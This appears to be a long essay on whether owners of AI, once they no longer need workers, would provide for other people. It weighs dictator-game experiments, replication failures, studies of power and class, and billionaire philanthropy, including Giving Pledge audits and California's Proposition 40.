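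Just over half of the students held one of three simple views of fairness. About 10% equalised pay whether the winner had won by luck or by work, 23% left pay unequal even after a coin toss, and 23% equalised it only when luck had decided the winner. The remaining 44% fitted none of these views. Many of them moved more money after a coin toss than after a fair contest, but still let the lucky worker keep the larger share. Undergraduates in Cornell's business programme made similar choices, so the MBA course probably isn't the cause. People who want to run companies may already think this way at 19, much as computer science students already held many of the technology founders' opinions.

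### The claim that richer people behave worse

In 2012 the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues published *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior*, a set of seven studies which reported that upper-class people were more likely to lie, cheat and break traffic laws. In one study, observers at a road junction recorded that expensive cars cut in front of others more often than cheaper ones did. The result was popular with newspapers, and people still cite it as an established fact about the rich.

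The seven successes were a reason for doubt. The studies were fairly small, and small studies often miss effects that exist. Discover magazine reported that the psychologist Gregory Francis had argued that such a perfect record was too good to be believed. If each study had a 60% chance of detecting a real effect, all seven would succeed less than 3% of the time. The usual explanation is that researchers left out some failures or adjusted their analyses until they found an effect.

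Later attempts to reproduce results from the 2012 paper mostly failed. FORRT, an open-science organisation that keeps an atlas of replications, lists two failures and one mixed result. One of the failures, *Social status and unethical behavior* (Jung and colleagues, 2023), repeated two of the field studies with larger samples and an analysis plan fixed in advance, and found no sign that higher-status people behaved worse. An earlier claim by Piff's group, that poorer people give more in dictator games, also failed to replicate. Some researchers proposed a narrower claim, that the rich are ungenerous only where inequality is high. The atlas lists one replication of it, which also failed.

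Large surveys of behaviour point mildly in the opposite direction. Korndörfer and colleagues (2015) ran eight studies with large, representative samples from several countries. Higher-class people were mostly more likely to donate to charity, and they gave a larger percentage of their income. *Social class and prosociality* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, combined 471 studies with 2.3 million participants and found a positive correlation of 0.065 between class and helpful behaviour. This accounts for less than half of 1% of the variation between people, so we can infer almost nothing about how generous someone is from knowing that they are rich.

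Wu's team also found that the correlation was 0.065 for public behaviour and 0.016 for private behaviour, so most of the small advantage of better-off people disappears when nobody can see them. This is discouraging if we hope that the rich have more internalized concern than others, but it gives no reason to think that they have less.

Social class may also affect helping in two opposite ways that partly cancel out. Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026) reanalysed Wu's data in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*. Better-off people compared well with working-class people when helping cost money, which they could afford, and less well when it meant dealing with someone face to face. The researchers argue that working-class people help more in person because they depend on one another and come to see themselves as connected. On this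 account, an owner who depends on nobody and never meets anyone poor would have the money to help but would lack that sense of connection.

### Rich and poor households with somebody else's letter

Comparing rich and poor people fairly in an experiment is hard because $10 is worth more to a poor person. To get around this problem, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021), in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, put envelopes addressed to somebody else through the doors of 180 rich and 180 poor households in a medium-sized Dutch city. The rich households' wealth averaged about €2.5 million, and the poor households' about €27,000.

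Each envelope held a handwritten card from a grandfather to his grandson and, visible through the paper, either a banknote or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use. Returning it took about three minutes, and nobody knew researchers were watching.

| Contents of the envelope | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer card, useless to the finder | 86% | 48% |
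| Cash | 77% | 28% |

Cash reduced returns more in poor households, where people needed it more. Poor households also returned fewer envelopes as the weeks passed after payday, but rich households did not. After the researchers adjusted for these pressures and for the distance to a postbox, the rich were still 31 percentage points more likely to return a transfer card. Among other checks, the researchers posted 85 letters correctly from the same neighbourhoods to see whether the mail was at fault, and all but one arrived.

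An older method, dropping stamped letters on pavements, gives a similar result. Holland, Silva and Mace (2012), in *Lost Letter Measure of Variation in Altruistic Behaviour in 20 Neighbourhoods*, found that the odds of a letter coming back were 91% lower in London's poorest areas than in its wealthiest. If 90% came back from the wealthiest, for example, about 45% would come back from the poorest. But whoever picks up a letter in the street may not live there, so the Dutch experiment is better evidence.

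The Dutch experiment does well on secrecy and fairly well on its sample, two of the four checks for judging a study. Its weak point is how little people had to give up, since returning the envelope took only three minutes. The envelope also plainly belonged to someone else, so returning it took honesty and a little trouble but didn't require people to give away their own property, as providing for strangers does.

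### Removing the constraints one at a time

The ordinary dictator game overstates private generosity because the experimenter can see who gave what. Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith (1994) ran the game so that even the experimenter could not tell who made which choice. About two-thirds of dictators then kept everything, compared with about a fifth in the ordinary version.

The people who still give under those rules seem to be sincere. Koch and Normann (2008) compared a game with this double anonymity to one in which recipients received the money without learning where it came from or that there had been a game. Giving did not fall detectably. Dictators who wanted to look good had presumably already stopped giving when the experimenter could no longer identify them, and those who still gave did not need the recipient to know.

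Outside such strict conditions, many people care what the recipient thinks, even a recipient who can do nothing to them. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) let dictators with $10 to divide leave the game with $9 instead, in which case the recipient got nothing and never heard about the game. Neither selfishness nor concern for the recipient explains leaving, since a dictator who stayed could keep all $10 or share it. Yet 28% left in one experiment and 43% in another. When the recipient would not learn where the money came from even if the dictator stayed, only one dictator in 24 paid to leave. Like the householders who avoided the charity collector, these people were willing to give if asked but preferred not to be asked.

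Staying ignorant of the consequences lets people avoid being generous almost as effectively as leaving does. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) had dictators choose between $6 for themselves with $1 for the recipient, and $5 each. When dictators could see both people's payoffs, 74% chose the even split. In a second version, the screen hid the recipient's payoffs, and dictators could click a button to reveal them for free, but nearly half didn't. Among those whose hidden payoffs were the same as in the first version, only 38% chose the even split. The drop is probably smaller than this experiment suggests. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023) combined later studies of the same kind and found that about 40% of people avoided the information and that generous choices fell by about 16 percentage points.

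This matters more for an owner of AI than almost any other result from dictator games. Employers today learn something about their workers' lives because they need those workers to turn up. An owner with no workers could easily know nothing about people outside their own circle, and so could neglect them without ever deciding to.

John List (2007) changed the dictator's options. In his basic version, both players had $5, and the dictator received another $5, any of which she could give to the recipient. About 71% gave something, and the average gift was $1.33. When dictators could also take up to $5 from the recipient, only 10% gave anything, and the average dictator took $2.48. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) found a similar reversal in Britain, but in a replication with 165 dictators in Botswana, the option to take reduced giving by much less.

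People seem to judge their own generosity against the other options they have. A decent person gives a little when the meanest option is to give nothing, but feels decent giving nothing when they could take everything. Owners with automated police could take what other people have as well as refuse to share, so they might think it kind enough to let people keep their land and savings.

Jeffrey Winking and Nicholas Mizer (2013) tested people who did not know they were in an experiment. At bus stops in Las Vegas, an actor told a waiting stranger that he was leaving town and handed over $20 in casino chips. A second actor stood nearby. In one version, the first actor mentioned that the stranger could share the chips with the other man. Nobody shared any chips in either version. When the actor explained that it was an experiment, many people shared, much as they do in a laboratory.

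Winking and Mizer's result seems to contradict the Dutch envelopes, since nobody in either study knew that researchers were involved. Ownership probably explains the difference. The Dutch householders held a boy's present, while the people in Las Vegas held chips that a stranger had given them, next to a man with no obvious need for the chips or claim to them. Players in laboratory dictator games behave the same way. When Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren (2002) made players earn the money first and guaranteed their anonymity, more than nine in ten kept all of it. An owner of AI would be in a similar position to the people in Las Vegas, or to the players who earned their money, unless she came to believe that part of what her machines produce belongs to other people.

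### Larger sums and less watching

Almost all these results come from sums that nobody would miss, which could mislead in either direction. People might give more readily than they would at higher stakes, because feeling generous costs them only $3. They might also give less readily, because the recipient can manage without $3, whereas people without work in an automated economy might need the owners' money to eat.

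Even a very small cost can discourage people from helping. In the lost-letter study *Human altruistic tendencies vary with both the costliness of selfless acts and socioeconomic status*, finders were about half as likely to return a letter if they probably had to go and buy a stamp.

On the other hand, people can be generous with large sums. Dwyer, Brady and colleagues (2023) followed 200 people in seven countries who had each received $10,000 from a wealthy couple, with almost no conditions. On average, they spent more than $6,400 on purchases benefiting others, including nearly $1,700 on charity. The researchers asked half to post their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private, and both groups were about equally generous. But "others" included family and friends, the participants knew that researchers would see how they spent the money, and the money was an unexpected gift,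 which people may feel they ought to share.

None of these experiments tested whether a very rich person would give away a large part of what she regarded as her own fortune if she believed that nobody would ever know. The millionaires in the Dutch bank study had very little at stake, and the people in Las Vegas had privacy but no wealth. The experiments also involved only a single gift, whereas an owner of AI might have to provide for people every year for the rest of her life, while competing with rivals who spent the same money on more machines.

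### Power and character

Even an owner who passed all of these tests today might behave differently with complete control. The studies of power examine whether power changes people or lets them act on values they already had.

In *Relationship orientation as a moderator of the effects of social power* (2001), Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh argued that the effects of power depend on how a person approaches relationships. They distinguished people who feel responsible for others' needs from people who treat relationships as exchanges, then used cues to make participants think of power without telling them. In one study, participants sat in either a professor's chair or the visitor's chair and divided a set of tasks between themselves and a latecomer. In the professor's chair, the responsible people took more of the long tasks, and the exchange-minded people left more of them for the other person.

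The chair study used a method called priming, and many well-known priming results have failed to replicate in other laboratories. FORRT's replication list for the journal that published the study includes no replication of it, but does include a failed replication of another priming paper that Bargh co-wrote in the same year.

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012) reached a similar conclusion. They asked some participants to write about a time when they had power and others to describe an ordinary day. Everyone could then take up to 10 points from a shared pool, at the expense of the group. Among those who had written about power, people for whom being moral was central to their identity took about 5.5 points, while people for whom it mattered less took about 7.5. In a separate survey of working adults, power at work was also linked to selfish behaviour mainly among people with a weaker moral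 identity. But writing about power is a weak substitute for having it. When researchers repeated a different study that used remembered power, they reproduced only some of the original effects, and FORRT lists the result as mixed.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave people actual power over other players' money. Leaders decided what they and their followers would earn, and could choose options that raised their own pay while reducing the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense, and so were leaders with more options. Because the researchers assigned the number of followers and the range of options at random, differences in character can't explain the result.

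In the second experiment, with 240 participants, the researchers measured honesty in advance and followed leaders over repeated decisions. Honest people made fewer harmful choices at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power as the game went on. The effect was strongest in leaders with both a lot of power and high testosterone.

If that pattern holds for larger stakes, choosing decent owners would help less than it seems, because we can only observe their decency before they have complete power. The evidence for this is weak, since it comes from one pair of laboratory experiments in which followers lost only a few francs. Still, the experiments that found behavior depended mainly on character mostly just reminded people of power, while those that gave people power found that it changed how they behaved.

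## What the very rich give, measured against what they own and what they pledged

It would be too expensive to test experimentally how billionaires would treat a billion dollars, but the record of charitable gifts gives some idea. Large gifts reveal donors' preferences because donors give their own money, some of them year after year. Most donors also receive tax relief and public thanks, so the record may overstate what they would give if there were no taxes or public recognition.

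Most very rich Americans have given away a small share of what they own, and a few have given away most of it. Estimates of the typical share depend on how we count.

### The same gifts as four different percentages

The 400 richest Americans have given at least $366 billion to charity over their lifetimes, according to *Najbogatijih 400 Amerikanaca doniralo svega 4,4 posto bogatstva*, an article in Forbes' Bosnian edition about the magazine's 2026 count. Their combined wealth rose by $1.4 trillion, or 21%, in the year before the count, to about $8 trillion. Forbes puts their giving at 4.4% of their wealth, but other percentages can be calculated from the same figures.

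| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime gifts as a share of wealth plus gifts | $366bn ÷ ($8,000bn + $366bn) | 4.4% |
| Lifetime gifts as a share of wealth alone | $366bn ÷ $8,000bn | 4.6% |
| One year's gifts as a share of wealth | $47bn ÷ $8,000bn | 0.6% |
| One year's gifts as a share of that year's gain | $47bn ÷ ($1,400bn + $47bn) | 3.2% |

The $47 billion is the increase in the list members' total lifetime giving since the previous year's count. It only roughly measures one year's gifts, because anyone who joins or leaves the list also adds or removes their past giving.

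The giving rate, a year's gifts divided by that year's wealth, is the most useful of these figures for judging whether the rich would provide for others, because people who depended on the rich would need money every year. If all $47 billion had been split equally among the 340 million people in the United States, each would have received about $140.

When Forbes calculates the share of wealth that people have given away, it adds their past gifts to their current wealth, because they would still have that money if they hadn't donated it. This makes little difference for the 400 as a group but a large one for people who have given away much of their wealth. The investor George Soros has given away $24.2 billion and has $8.6 billion left. His gifts equal 281% of his remaining wealth, but 74% by Forbes' method.

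The share of their wealth that donors have given away can fall even while they keep giving. Forbes grades each person on this share from 1 to 5, and in 2025 the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar dropped from the top grade because his wealth had grown by $2.4 billion, according to Graphic Online's *Here is why America's Richest Billionnaires are getting richer, according to Forbes*.

Income is a worse yardstick for billionaires' giving than for other people's. Suppose a founder owns $10 billion in shares, takes a salary of $1 million and gives away $500,000. He has given half his income and 0.005% of his wealth. If his shares rose by 10% that year, his gift was 0.05% of that gain. So the large surveys that found better-off people giving a bigger percentage of their income are weak evidence about people whose fortunes grow mostly through share prices.

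### Money set aside and money received

Many large gifts go to an organisation that the donor controls, and years can pass before the money reaches a charity that runs a clinic or a food bank. The most common kind is the private foundation, a charity funded and controlled by one donor or family. In the United States, the donor gets the tax deduction when they give the money to the foundation, which must then spend about 5% of its assets a year.

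Running costs count towards the 5%. *The Giving Pledge at 15* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Conrad N. Hilton Foundation had $7.1 billion in 2023 and made grants of $280 million, or 3.9%. Its overheads of $67 million brought the total to 4.9%. The foundation of Steve Case, who co-founded America Online, made about $900,000 in grants over five years and paid nearly $1.6 million to trustees and its best-paid staff.

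A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gets the deduction at once and then recommends grants, with no deadline for making them. These funds need not disclose who gave them money. A foundation can meet its 5% requirement by paying into one. Collins and colleagues found that 73% of the grants from the hedge fund manager Paul Singer's foundation between 2014 and 2023 went to donor-advised funds. This money counted as paid out, but outsiders cannot tell how much of it has reached a working charity.

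Some billionaires instead use an ordinary company to make both gifts and investments. They get no tax deduction for the money they put in, but they can spend it on politics or business and disclose very little.

A donor's record can look very different depending on whether it counts money set aside for charity or only money that charities have received. Collins and colleagues estimated that Elon Musk had given $8.4 billion, mostly to his own foundation and to donor-advised funds, which was a cumulative 2.3% of his $364 billion fortune. Gazzetta's *Οι πιο γενναιόδωροι δισεκατομμυριούχοι στις ΗΠΑ* reported in February 2026 that Forbes, which counts only money paid out to charities, put his giving at $500 million and his wealth at $780 billion, or 0.06%. The first share is about 35 times the second. Musk's fortune only about doubled between the two dates, while $8.4 billion is 17 times $500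 million, so most of the gap comes from what counts as a gift.

Tax relief makes it still harder to say what a gift cost the donor. Collins and colleagues estimate that the richest 0.1% of American households save up to 74 cents in income, capital gains and estate tax for each dollar they give. At that limit, a $100 million gift costs the donor and heirs $26 million, and other taxpayers cover the rest.

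### Why the totals disagree

Altrata, a company that sells data on wealthy people, estimated that American billionaires had publicly donated or pledged about $185 billion in ten years. Burleigh (2025), in *America’s billionaires are worth $5.7 trillion*, calculated that this was 3.25% of the $5.7 trillion owned by 1,135 billionaires. The average of $18.5 billion a year is about 0.3% of their current wealth. The true annual rate was higher, because billionaires were less wealthy for most of the decade.

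Altrata's estimate includes promises donors have not yet paid, which should make it larger than Forbes' count. Yet Forbes' lifetime total for just 400 people rose by $32 billion in the year to 2025 and by $47 billion in the year after. The most likely explanation is that Altrata missed many gifts that donors made quietly or through foundations.

Forbes's data also has gaps. It could not find enough information to grade 17 of the 400, and some donors avoid publicity. Ken Langone, who co-founded Home Depot, and his wife Elaine prefer to give anonymously and have no foundation whose records anyone could check. But even if the 400 had secretly given as much again as Forbes found, their cumulative share would rise only from 4.4% to 8.4%.

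Total giving in the United States is much larger, at $617 billion in 2025, according to the standard yearly estimate from Giving USA (*charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*). Individuals gave 64% of this, foundations 19% and companies 7%, and the other 10% came from bequests. The total includes ordinary people's gifts to their churches, so it is a poor measure of what the very rich give. It can also count the same dollar twice, once when a donor puts it into a foundation and again when the foundation grants it to a charity.

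Total giving rose by 3% after inflation in 2025. Billionaires' wealth rose by 16% in the same year, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### A handful of donors give most of the money

More than 40% of the Forbes 400 have given away less than 1% of their wealth, and nearly 80% have given less than 5%. The median therefore lies between 1% and 5%, probably closer to 1%. About 45 have given nothing or almost nothing. In the 2025 count, eleven had given 20% or more.

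| Donor | Given so far | Wealth left | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuck Feeney, duty-free shops (died 2023) | $8bn | Very little | Nearly all |
| George Soros, investor | $24.2bn | $8.6bn | 74% |
| Laura and John Arnold, energy trading | $4.8bn | $2.9bn | 62% |
| MacKenzie Scott, Amazon shares | $26bn | $35bn | 43% |
| Warren Buffett, investor | $72.6bn | $144bn | 34% |
| Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates, Microsoft | $58bn | $136bn | 30% |
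| Median member of the Forbes 400 | – | – | 1% to 5% |

These figures come from counts made in 2025 and 2026. Those for Soros and Buffett include only money paid out, while those for the Arnolds and the Gateses also include money still in their foundations.

The 25 largest living donors have given $275 billion, or 14% of their combined wealth, according to Infobae's *Quiénes son los mayores filántropos de Estados Unidos y cuánto dinero donaron* (2026). Forbes' totals for everyone on the Forbes 400 were $319 billion a few months before that estimate and $366 billion a few months after. The two lists don't match exactly, but the top 25 probably account for about four-fifths of everything the 400 have given. The other 375 or so would then have given between 1% and 2% of their wealth.

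Richer people do not reliably give more, even in dollars. Only 19 of the 50 biggest American donors of 2025 were among the 400 richest people (Fortune, 2026).

Scott and her former husband, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, make an unusually good comparison because both fortunes consist largely of Amazon shares and both people live under American tax law. Scott received $38 billion in their 2019 divorce. She gave away $7.2 billion in 2025 alone (Lake, 2026), about a fifth of her current wealth. Bezos and his wife, Lauren Sánchez Bezos, have given $4.7 billion in their lifetimes. Outside pressures cannot easily explain the difference in their giving.

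Scott may simply be more generous, but she also didn't found the company. Cecilia Conrad, who runs the philanthropic organisation Lever for Change, told Forbes that women and people who did not create their own fortunes often seem less attached to the money, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, World's Richest Man, Has Donated Just 0.06% of His Fortune*. Her observation fits the survey finding that self-made rich Americans accept inequality more readily than those born rich. Both are discouraging signs of how much the founders of AI companies would give.

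### How much reaches poor people

Billionaires give heavily to universities and hospitals. Altrata estimates that about $90 billion of the $185 billion went to education or medicine. Collins and colleagues found that at least 24 of the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed the Giving Pledge in 2010 gave most of their charitable money to institutions they had founded, nearly all of them medical or educational.

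The oil investor T. Boone Pickens gave $135 million to Oklahoma State University in 2006, the largest individual gift that any college sports programme had received. A year later he gave the Red Cross $7 million, the largest individual gift in the charity's history.

About 15% of American donors' gifts in 2025 went to social services such as food banks and homeless shelters, according to Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026). Jon Bergdoll, who wrote the article and is the lead analyst for Giving USA, associates gifts to education with wealthier donors, so social services may well receive less than 15% of billionaires' gifts.

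A charity's category doesn't reliably show who benefits. Gates' spending on vaccines for children in poor countries counts as health or international aid. Langone's gifts to New York University's medical school count as health or education, and they helped make tuition free for students who will mostly become well-paid doctors. Former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer has promised $170 million a year for ten years for preschool education in Washington State, which will probably help poor families more than a gift to a university would.

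None of these counts records the incomes of the people who benefit. Outside a few donors such as Gates and Scott, it seems likely that only a minority of the money goes to people in need. A rich person who is glad to fund a concert hall may not want to support strangers. Even the giving rate of 0.6% is therefore too optimistic an estimate of what the rich would give to people who depended on them for food and housing.

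### What the rich leave when they die

A charitable bequest mainly reduces what the heirs inherit and does not affect the donor's comfort while alive. A will therefore shows how a rich person weighs the needs of strangers against the wishes of their own family.

Charitable bequests in the United States totaled $62 billion in 2025, up 16.6% from 2024 after adjusting for inflation. The very rich make most of these gifts, and one estate can noticeably change the national total. The estate of Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder who died in 2018, gave $3.1 billion in 2025, 5% of all bequests.

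Taxes affect bequests as well. The federal estate tax takes up to 40% of what a very rich person leaves to heirs but nothing from what goes to charity, so it lowers the cost of charitable bequests, as a deduction does for gifts. Albert Ueltschi, who made his fortune in flight training, signed the Giving Pledge in 2012, a month before he died, and wrote of wanting to help other people. But Collins and colleagues report that his will had an unusually explicit condition, leaving money to charity only if an estate tax was in force when he died. The tax had lapsed in 2010 but was back by then, so the charities received the money.

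The clause shows that without the tax Ueltschi preferred to leave his whole estate to his heirs. It doesn't prove that he was indifferent to other people, since he had supported charities for the blind throughout his life. We can't tell from one will how common his preference is, and most wills don't reveal such preferences as openly.

### Did signers keep the Giving Pledge?

Gates, French Gates and Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. Signers promise to give most of their wealth to charity, during their lifetimes or in their wills. The pledge's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that signers give at their own pace and choose their own causes. More than 250 people, couples and families from 30 countries have signed. The promise has no legal force, and the organisers don't track whether signers keep it.

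Collins and colleagues tried to piece together donors' gifts from foundations' tax returns, press reports and the donors' own announcements. Their count included money that donors had put into foundations. They work for the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank that favours higher taxes on large fortunes.

Of the 57 Americans who signed the pledge in 2010, counting each couple or family once, 43 were living in 2025, and 32 of those were still billionaires. These 32 had given away 17.8% of their combined wealth, including past gifts in that wealth. Gates, French Gates and Buffett account for more than half of the money. Without them, the share would be roughly 12%. Only the Arnolds had given away half.

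By the audit's count, only one living couple has kept the pledge, but signers may wait until they die, so the others haven't broken it. The count also leaves out the 11 living signers who were no longer billionaires. This excludes some of the signers most likely to have kept it, since seven of the 11 were no longer billionaires largely because they had given so much away. David and Barbara Green, for instance, were worth as much as $13.7 billion before they gave away ownership of Hobby Lobby, their chain of craft shops.

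Signers who have died provide a fairer test. Collins and colleagues judged that 8 of 22 dead American signers had given away at least half their wealth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025) names the eight, who include Feeney, Pickens and the hotel heir Barron Hilton. On average, the 22 had given away 43% of their wealth.

These figures call for some caution because they are inconsistent. The audit lists 8 signers who succeeded and 13 who did not, which makes 21 rather than 22. It also values all 22 fortunes at $43.4 billion, although 14 of the same people supposedly had $59 billion together.

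The formula for the dead is a more serious problem because it counts bequests twice in the denominator. It divides all gifts, including bequests, by wealth at death plus all gifts, but wealth at death already includes the bequests. Someone who gave nothing in life and left 60% of a $1 billion estate to charity would score 0.6 ÷ (1 + 0.6), or 37.5%, and would appear to have broken the promise.

This seems to have lowered the score of the banker David Rockefeller, who gave about $1 billion during his life and left $700 million to charity from an estate of $3.3 billion. Collins and colleagues put his share at roughly a third, but counting the bequest only once gives 1.7 ÷ (3.3 + 1.0), or 40%. That is still less than half, but the same correction could have put a signer who was closer to half over the threshold. Some estates are still giving money away. Allen's gift in 2025 came too late for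 the audit and probably brings his share to a little under 30%.

Many news reports give a harsher figure. Lutz (2025), in *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*, wrote that only 9 of the 256 signers had followed through, and Burleigh repeated it. The nine are evidently the eight dead signers who followed through plus the Arnolds. But the audit covered at most 65 signers, the 43 living Americans from 2010 and the 22 dead, so it is not evidence that the other 191 failed. Of the 22 dead signers, whose time to give has run out, 8 (36%) followed through.

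The Giving Pledge told Fortune that the audit was misleading because it relied on incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations. The complaint about data is fair, and Collins and colleagues say that their record is incomplete. But they did count gifts to foundations, which came to $164 billion, or 80% of all the giving they found.

Like the auditors, French Gates is critical of her fellow signers. She answered "No" when asked whether they had given enough, according to Lake (2026), in *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*.

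### Why generous people keep getting richer

The 32 living signers who were still billionaires had become 283% richer since 2010. Compounded over 15 years, that is growth of about 9.4% a year. Collins and colleagues give almost 19% because they divided 283 by 15, which ignores compounding.

If a fortune earns a return r each year and its owner gives away a share g, after n years it will be worth

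W × (1 + r − g)^n

where W is the starting amount. It shrinks only if g is larger than r. The table shows what happens to a $10 billion fortune over 15 years at a return of 9.4%.

| Giving rate | Total given | Fortune after 15 years | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $1.7bn | $35.4bn | 5% |
| 5% | $10.3bn | $19.1bn | 35% |
| 9.4% | $14.1bn | $10.0bn | 59% |
| 15% | $15.5bn | $4.2bn | 79% |

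A donor who gives away 5% of her fortune every year hands over more than she started with. She still ends up almost twice as rich, and has given away less than half of the total she has given and kept. The recipients benefit from her growing wealth too, because her yearly gifts nearly double. But she can give steadily while her power over other people grows.

The actual signers gave less than this. Their gifts total nearly $200 billion, and their wealth grew from about $237 billion to $908 billion. If they made every gift after 2010, they gave just under 3% of their wealth a year. Some of the gifts were older, so the true rate was lower. Their investments must also have returned more than 9.4% a year, since their wealth grew that fast even after their giving.

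Fast growth makes the pledge hard to keep, but it is only a partial excuse for those who haven't kept it. Scott has shown that a person can give away about a fifth of a very large fortune in a year. Founders may have a better reason to hold back, because selling or giving away shares can mean losing control of the company. AI fortunes could grow much faster than 9.4% a year, and their owners would have the same reason to keep their shares.

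### The case for giving later

Giving late may do more good than giving early. If it grows at 9.4% a year, $1 billion becomes $3.8 billion in 15 years. Waiting is better if the good a dollar can do falls by less than 9.4% a year. A donor who waits may also learn which charities work.

Between 2001 and 2016, the venture capitalist John Doerr and his wife Anne put $34 million into their foundation, largely in shares of young companies such as Google and Amazon. The shares rose so much that the foundation has made an estimated $583 million in grants and still has $227 million. A charity that was given those shares and sold them at once would have received far less.

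But they picked some of the most successful companies in history, and other donors lose money while they wait. Pickens' investments lost about half their value in the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The benefits of early gifts can also grow over time, since a child who gets treatment this year may learn and earn more for decades. The investor David Rubenstein has urged his fellow signers to give sooner for a similar reason.

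The living billionaires who signed had given 17.8%, while the dead signers had given an average of 43%. This gives the defence some support, because we would expect such a difference if people saved their largest gifts for the end. However, the two groups are different people, and large fortunes count differently in the two averages.

A better test would follow the same donors as they age. If they are waiting to give, their giving rates should rise in old age and their estates should give most of what is left to charity. Another test is whether they will commit the money now. Donors who only want it to grow first lose little by placing it in an irrevocable charitable trust with a payment date, so those who refuse may want to keep the option of changing their minds.

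That option matters more if AI weakens the constraints on the rich. A promise to give in 2050 may have seemed safe when courts, newspapers and tax authorities could press the donor to keep it. If those pressures were gone by 2050, the gift would depend only on whether she still wanted to make it.

### Fewer billionaires want to sign

The Giving Pledge attracted 57 American signers in 2010. Only 4 people or families from any country joined in 2024, and 14 in 2025 (Angelo 2026, *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge*). Some decline was natural, because the billionaires who already planned to give would have signed first. But there are also far more billionaires now who could be asked to sign.

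Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal, has tried to speed up the decline. He told The New York Times that he had discouraged people from signing and encouraged some signers to withdraw. He called the pledge an "Epstein-adjacent, fake Boomer club", a reference to Gates' ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Thiel also says he warned Musk that his money would go to left-wing charities chosen by Gates. Under the pledge's terms, however, signers choose their own causes.

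The economist Tyler Cowen also welcomes the decline, for a different reason. In *Good Riddance to the 'Giving Pledge'* (2026), he describes the pledge as a vote for "affectation and image over substance" and suggests that some billionaires may have turned to political giving or put their money back into their companies instead. He may be right that a public letter is poor evidence of generosity, but these alternatives may not be better for poor people. A new factory may do more good than a donated museum, but the billionaire who builds the factory still owns it.

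The rich have kept giving despite the drop in signatures. The top American donors gave $22.4 billion in 2025, 35% more than in 2024, though well below the $38.9 billion of 2021. Soros, the most generous person on the Forbes list relative to his wealth, never signed.

Still, the decline suggests that many of the earlier signers were motivated partly by praise. The praise has faded since 2010, while the cost of signing has stayed close to nothing. It is harder to tell whether the signers' gifts will also fall off, because most of the money is not yet due.

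### How to score a pledge

Two promises to "give away half" can be worth very different amounts to the people they are meant to help. Five questions bring out most of the difference:

- Amount: what share of the donor's wealth does the promise cover, and on what date? Half of a fortune at the time of signing is only about 13% of it after 15 years of growth at 9.4%.
- Deadline: when must the money reach working charities? Gates has said that his foundation will spend everything and close by 2045. The Giving Pledge sets no date except the signer's death, and an estate can take years to pay after that.
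- Legal force: could anyone make the donor or the heirs pay? A signer can withdraw a public letter, but cannot lawfully take back money from an irrevocable charitable trust.
- Recipient: does the money go to a working charity or to the donor's own foundation, and do the people who finally benefit need it?
- Control kept by the donor: who can change the plan later? Buffett began giving shares to the Gates Foundation every year in 2006, and in 2026 he stopped.

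## How the very rich respond to taxes

A donor who gives away $1 billion decides who receives it, when, and on what conditions, and may have a hospital named after her. She gives up that control and recognition if she pays the money in tax, because voters and officials decide how to spend it. A rich person can therefore give generously and still fight every tax, so we can't tell from her gifts how she responds when other people claim a share of her money. The difference also matters to people who need help, because a family with a legal right to health insurance doesn't lose it when a donor loses interest in funding health care.

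A tax also makes others pay. Suppose a tax would cost a billionaire b dollars and raise R dollars in total. Let c be the value she puts on a dollar's worth of help to other people, compared with a dollar of her own, and let e be the good she expects each dollar of revenue to do. If none of it goes to waste, e is 1. If she thinks the tax would do more harm than good, e is below zero. By her own values, the tax is worth having if

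c × e × R > b

If 200 billionaires would each pay the same amount, R is 200 times b. If e is 1, a billionaire should support the tax as long as c is above 0.005, which means she values a dollar of help at more than half a cent. To make the same payment alone, she would need c above 1, and hardly anyone cares about strangers that much. Never volunteering extra tax is therefore weak evidence that a billionaire doesn't care about others. But one who opposes a tax on all billionaires either cares very little about the people it would help, expects the money to do little good, or objects to such taxes on principle.

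### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of billionaires who lived in the state on 1 January. According to the official analysis, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), the tax would generally have exempted real estate, pensions and retirement accounts. Taxpayers could have spread their payments over five years for an extra charge. Healthcare would have received 90% of the money. The sponsor, the healthcare workers' union SEIU-UHW, wanted to replace federal health funding that Congress cut in 2025.

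California voters rejected Proposition 40, a tax on billionaires, by 52.8% to 47.2%. Wealthy opponents gave $378.4 million to defeat it, while its supporters raised $33.5 million, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who started the main opposition committee, Building a Better California, gave about $102 million of the opponents' money. That was roughly 40 times what he had spent on politics in the previous two decades, according to IBTimes UK's *California Billionaire Tax Fight Draws Over $100 Million From Sergey Brin*.

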